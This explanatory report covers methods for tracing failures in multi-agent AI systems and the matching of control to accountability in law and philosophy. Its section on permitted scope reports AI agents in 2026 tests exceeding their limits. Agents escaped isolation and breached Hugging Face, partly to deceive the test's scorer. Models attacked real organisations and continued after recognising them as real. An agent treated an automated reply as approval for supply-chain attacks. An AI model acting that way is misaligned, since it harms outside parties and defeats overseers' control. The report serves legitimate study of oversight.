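On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a simpler method, in which the model revises its whole answer, repaired 80.3%. The simpler method made larger changes, so its repairs reveal less about where the error was. CausalFlow also requires agents to record their work in a structured format, which reduced their initial accuracy in mathematics from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

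### Inferring dependencies from the log

Graph-based methods analyse the log without rerunning anything. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which uses a language model to divide a log into subtasks, write a standard of success for each, and draw arrows showing which steps used the results of others. CHIEF then works backwards from the failure. If a faulty step had valid inputs, CHIEF places the error there, and if the inputs were already wrong, it looks further back. It disregards errors that a later step corrected. When given the correct answer to the research question, CHIEF identifies the right step in 52.0% of logs from assembled teams and 29.3% of those from Magentic-One.

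*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for arrows: a model must judge that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about. The method then estimates how correcting each candidate step would change the final answer. It averaged 44.8% and 20.7% on the same two sets of logs, across six language models. These methods use the vocabulary of counterfactuals, but their arrows and predicted outcomes are a model's judgments, which no intervention has tested.

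Knowing where information came from isn't always enough to trace a failure to one agent. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a log in which a program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. An arrow from the program to the agent would correctly show where the information came from, but not which of them made the error.

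BLADE therefore checks whether each agent used what it received faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an inherited one or repaired it. In tests on 1,228 failed runs, it identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model reading the whole log. Dependency arrows alone had mixed effects, but adding these checks improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of logs where Guo and colleagues tested them separately.

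### A repairable step may not be anyone's fault

Suppose a defective update passes the test, the release agent sends it out, and an outage follows. CausalFlow could replace the release with "hold the update back", which would prevent the outage, so the step would score 1. But only about 2% of updates that pass the test are defective, and the agent had no sign that this was one of them, so its degree of blame is 0.02. The replacement works because whoever wrote it knew about the outage.

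Shah's method avoids this kind of hindsight, because the agent chooses again with only the information it originally had. But it measures how much the agent's choices vary, which is also different from responsibility. An agent that releases every update, even after an alarm, would make the same choice in every rerun, so the method would show no effect at that step, although the agent's degree of blame after an alarm is 0.47. Forcing the agent to hold the update back would reveal the effect, but someone would first have to decide that the agent should have held it back.

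CHIEF and BLADE come closer to assessing what an agent could reasonably have done. CHIEF checks whether a step had valid inputs, and BLADE also counts it as an error if an agent relies on a claim it should have verified. But both can use only what is in the log, which often omits part of what an agent saw. TraceElephant, another benchmark, includes the inputs and tool records available at each step, which makes it easier to reconstruct the agent's observation scope. The language models that read the logs can also reason badly, so Wang, Wang and colleagues warn against using DCFA as an automatic judge of accountability.

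### When a tool or a message failed

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studied failures caused by something outside the agents. In a simulated payment system, messages between computers can arrive late, twice or not at all. In one case, a customer pays $24.99 for an order, but the payment confirmation gets lost. The agent checks repeatedly, sees no payment and passes the case on. The merchant ends up $28 worse off.

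A method that can change only the agent's actions attributes the whole $28 loss to the agent's decision not to ship the order at the start. Shipping then would have prevented the loss, but the agent had no evidence that the money had arrived. When Sharma restored the messages instead, the same agent handled the order perfectly. The loss occurred only when both faults were present, the missing confirmation and a reordered message from the bank, so the Shapley value for each is $14.

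Sharma created 365 cases in which message faults caused the loss. The agent-only method identified none of the causes and assigned $114,383.40 of losses to the agent. It could not have identified them because its model has no variables for messages. Sharma's method is a simplified stand-in for programs such as Shah's. Shah's own program can replace a tool's result, so it could represent some of these faults, but it looks for causes only by repeating the agent's choices.

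Sharma divides each loss into three parts:

- **Infrastructure:** how much the loss falls when all the messages arrive correctly.
- **Policy:** how much further it falls when the best available policy replaces the agent's.
- **Residual:** what remains even then.

The order of these changes can determine who seems to be at fault. One scripted agent lost an average of $134 per case, while the best policy lost $31 whether or not the messages were faulty. These figures allow two divisions:

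| First change | Infrastructure | Agent's policy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the messages, as Sharma does | $80 | $23 | $31 |
| Use the best policy | $0 | $103 | $31 |

The message faults caused much of the loss, but a more careful agent would have avoided that loss even with the faults. Deciding how much of the loss to blame on the agent therefore requires a standard for how well it should cope with unreliable messages. Sharma tested only scripted agents that always act the same way in the same situation, so the results don't show how often language-model agents would face this problem.

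### Practical limits

A language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same input even at its least random setting. Shah's program therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A model running alone on a local computer with a fixed random seed can reproduce them exactly.

Tracing a failure through reruns can take a lot of computation. Magentic-One logs average 52 steps, so 20 reruns from each step would take more than 1,000 partial runs. FAMAS, a method that compares repeated runs statistically, uses about 432,000 tokens (units of text) per Magentic-One log, while CHIEF uses 55,000. But FAMAS identifies the right step in 41.4% of these logs when given the correct answer, compared with 29.3% for CHIEF. In Sharma's simulation, finding the smallest set of messages to repair took 2.3 replays on average, compared with 280.1 for calculating Shapley values.

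Rerunning an agent could repeat its side effects, such as sending a second payment or deleting more files, and it can't restore the outside world to its earlier state. Shah excludes real tools with such effects and uses simulated ones. Naagarajan and Streif could replay their customer-service runs because a fresh copy of the database restored the starting point. Investigators may not be able to do the same after an incident that affected outside systems.

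Each expert who labelled Who&When was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in Who&When Pro, some runs have several acceptable answers. The paper on MP-Bench, another benchmark, argues that many failures have more than one plausible explanation, and that benchmarks have a single correct answer only because of how researchers build them.

Combining answers from many cases can still give useful results when individual answers are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of the original GPT-4o methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, but not to tell whether that agent caused any particular failure.

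## What happens when control and accountability do not match?

In the release example, the company's promise to its customers determines who has to explain an outage, repair the damage or pay for it. The causal graph doesn't include that promise, so tracing the outage to a particular step doesn't settle who has these duties. We can add a list of who answers for each outcome, and to whom, and compare it with what each party can influence and see.

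### Accountability as a pattern in the graph

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) translates definitions of accountability from the social sciences into causal graphs. One definition, from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, describes a relationship between an agent with some power and the "principal" that gave it that power. The principal has the right to demand an explanation of the agent's decisions and to penalise the agent if it doesn't give one.

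In the graph, the agent's action A affects an outcome E, often through an intermediate step M, such as the power steering between a driver's hands and the wheels. An arrow also runs from A to the principal P, and M and E may have arrows to P too. No arrow leaves P, because the principal questions and penalises the agent outside the technical system.

The company's customers are the principal for outages. They notice an outage (F) but not the alarm (T) or the decision (D), so they know something went wrong but not what to ask about. A principal therefore needs an observation scope too, which usually means access to logs. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that the graph also shows what a company can leave out of its logs. Explaining an outcome doesn't require records of variables that have no influence on it.

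Other definitions of accountability lead to different requirements. RACI, a scheme that managers use to assign roles, allows several people to carry out a task but only one to answer for it. The accountable person instructs the others, which adds an arrow into A. The psychologist Angela Hall defines accountability by whether people expect somebody to evaluate their actions. A company could meet that definition by announcing random audits that it never carries out.

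Kacianka and Pretschner accept only people and legal entities, such as companies, as accountable agents. An AI system can cause an outcome, but a person or legal entity has to answer for it. They use "blame" for the social process of finding fault, rather than for Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame.

Their main example is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The safety driver was distracted and did not brake in time. Uber had also switched off a collision-avoidance system that Volvo had built into the car. Kacianka and Pretschner compare three possible designs:

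- If the driver can take over at any time, both the driver and Uber influence the car's path, and it is unclear which of them is accountable.
- If the driver's commands have to pass through Uber's software, the same problem remains.
- If the driver can't influence the car at all, the driver can't be accountable for a crash.

Accountability is clearest in the third design, but Kacianka and Pretschner note that manufacturers may prefer to keep a human involved because doing so makes their own accountability less clear.

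In their equations, who counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. A single variable stands for everything Uber does, so whenever Uber switches off Volvo's system, Uber's own software also steers away from the pedestrian. The model therefore can't represent the actual case, in which Uber switched off Volvo's system and its own software failed to react. In the model, a crash happens only if Volvo's system was off for some other reason, which makes Volvo one of the causes. If we use separate variables for Uber's two contributions, each of them is a cause, and so is the driver's failure to brake. Volvo is then not a cause, because enabling its system made no difference once Uber had switched it off.

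### Comparing the scopes

Suppose the company makes its human reviewer answer for outages. Whether this matches the reviewer's control depends on how the company has set up the job:

| Party | Can influence outages | Sees the alarm | Answers for outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes, to its customers |
| Reviewer with the test report and a veto | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the company |
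| Reviewer with a veto but no test report | Yes | No | Yes, to the company |
| Reviewer whose veto the software ignores | No | Yes | Yes, to the company |

In the AI agent's row, customers can still turn to the company, which answers for what the agent does. But if the company's terms of service excluded liability for automated decisions, customers would bear the losses themselves. The last two rows have the opposite problem, because the reviewer answers for outcomes they couldn't foresee or couldn't prevent.

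### Outcomes that nobody answers for

A new contract or law could make the company liable again. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a problem that is harder to fix. A machine that continues to learn while people use it can develop rules that its manufacturer didn't write and its operator can't predict. Matthias argued that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour unless they have enough control over it, and that nobody has enough control over these machines. If he is right, we would have to stop using them or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

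One reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A company that puts an unpredictable agent in charge of releases knows it is unpredictable, so we can judge the company for that decision, just as we can judge the reviewer who never opened the test report. This reply is convincing when the company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, but weaker when the agent does something nobody had reason to consider.

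Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding an explanation and better conduct in future, and that new technology doesn't end these practices. In a 2021 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there are responsibility gaps but distinguish four kinds: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and the active responsibility to prevent harm.

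A remedy for one kind of gap may not close another. Suppose a government office uses a program to decide who gets benefits and compensates everyone the program wrongly refuses. If no official can explain the refusals, a gap in public accountability remains. Making someone pay also doesn't show that they were at fault, so Matthias's argument is compatible with full compensation for every victim.

### People who answer for what they could not control

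In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its manufacturer, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Kacianka and Pretschner cite her work for the point that a "pilot error" often results from a complex interaction between pilots and machines.

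After the Uber crash, the police first blamed the pedestrian for crossing illegally. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber but later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

The driver had some control, because she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given her the job of supervising a car that usually drove itself, with no second person on board and Volvo's system switched off. A causal graph makes it easy to identify an operator with no influence, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary person in the driver's seat would have noticed the danger in time. To judge that, we would need evidence about how well people pay attention when a machine does most of a task.

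The company in the release example can correct the mismatch by giving the reviewer the test report, enough time to read it and a working veto, or by no longer holding the reviewer responsible for outages. Adding a second reviewer with the same limits would leave two people answering for outages without enough control over them.

### What an agent may do and what it can do

An agent's intervention scope can include variables it doesn't have permission to set. The company might permit its release agent to set only D, but give it a password that also works on the test system. The alarm would then be in the agent's actual intervention scope but not its permitted one.

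The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives each of its cybersecurity tests a scope and a set of rules. AISI counts it as cheating if a model goes outside the scope or does something that the rules prohibit. But what the designers of a test intend, what they tell the agent and what the agent can reach may all be different. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems in several tests:

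| Who ran the tests | Permitted | Reached | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work on isolated computers, without contact with other agents | The internet, other agents, Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, with its partner Irregular | Attacks on a simulated network, with no stated limits on where to look | The internet and three real organisations | Anthropic, working with Irregular |
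| AISI | Attacks on named simulated networks, with internet access for downloading tools | Real people and online services | AISI |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first case. In July, agents that were supposed to solve cybersecurity problems got around their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

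OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents knew roughly what they had permission to do, since they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly because they thought it would help the group deceive the program that scored the test.

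OpenAI had several chances to see the problem earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI also had a program for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the program's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

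OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. It later wrote that the incident should never have happened. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and set clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

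Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

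Here the agents had false information about their own scope. Believing that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, they attacked real systems without having to get around any barrier. But this explains how the attacks began better than why some of them continued:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but never stopped for that reason.
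- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet and then talked itself out of it. Malicious software that it published ran on 15 real systems.
- A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, although it criticises how far Mythos 5 went. It acknowledges that many factors contributed and that both it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, but it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commitment makes Anthropic's accountability scope wider than its causal contribution. It also means the repairs can start before anyone settles each party's share of the responsibility.

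AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs. Ten of them contained a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

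In a separate post about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes the boundary AISI intended from what AISI told the agents. The instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI accepts that its choices contributed to the incident. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable.

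### Does stating the limits help?

AISI later measured how often a model leaves its permitted scope, using simulated internet services so that nothing real was at risk. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the results were:

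| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Similarly, in the earlier attack on Hugging Face, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent told it to go ahead. Neither the automated reply nor the other agent had authority to extend the permitted scope. A statement of an agent's permissions therefore also has to specify who can change them.

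The percentages do not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But the results show that written limits don't reliably reduce what an agent can set. A company that relies on instructions alone has to plan for everything the agent's access allows.

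### Duties that follow control

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, divides duties between the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally. The duties are heaviest for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. A program that releases updates for an ordinary online service would probably not be high-risk.

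The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control.

The deployer also has to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. An employer that chooses which documents a screening program reads about each applicant is responsible for that choice. If the provider's program collects the documents itself and the employer can't change the selection, the duty doesn't apply to the employer. This rule closely resembles an intervention scope, because what each party is responsible for depends on what it can set.

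A party's role can also change with the control it exercises. For example, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties for the modified version.

The Act's rules on human oversight address the conditions that create moral crumple zones. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. In terms of scopes, overseers must have enough information and a way to intervene, but the Act doesn't guarantee them enough time or attention to use either.

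These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Liability without fault

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, determines when manufacturers have to compensate people for harm from defective products, which now explicitly include software. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

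The Directive defines "manufacturer's control" in two parts. A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer adds or modifies components, including software updates, or authorises someone else to do so. It is also within that control if the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. The second part resembles an intervention scope because it depends on what the manufacturer can do, not only on what it has done.

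Suppose a manufacturer sells a heating controller that it can update over the internet. A defect causes the heating to fail in winter, and a pipe bursts in the owner's home:

- If a faulty update created the defect, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the controller worked when it was sold.
- If the controller needed a safety update and the manufacturer didn't supply one, the manufacturer can be liable for the omission.
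- If the manufacturer supplied the update but the owner didn't install it, the missing update was beyond the manufacturer's control.

Before this directive, a manufacturer could usually defend itself by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence for software under the manufacturer's control, so the manufacturer stays accountable for as long as it can change the product.

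In other respects, the Directive is designed to separate liability from control and knowledge. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution to avoid it. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer can also be liable, even if it had no influence on the design and its only relevant decision was to import the product. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because someone else, such as a criminal who exploited a security flaw in the controller, contributed to the damage.

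Strict liability of this kind spares injured people from having to find out what happened inside a company. It also gives manufacturers a reason to look for defects, since not knowing about one is usually no excuse. The Directive has a narrow exception for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. The exception depends on what anyone could have known, rather than on the manufacturer's own observation scope.

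The injured person may still struggle to prove that a complex program was defective. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely true. These rules partly make up for the injured person's narrow observation scope.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. The company in the release example would also still have to rely on its contract with the vendor to recover losses from an outage.

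When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company may then seek contributions from the others. A method such as the Shapley value could help them divide the cost, but the injured person doesn't have to wait for them to agree.
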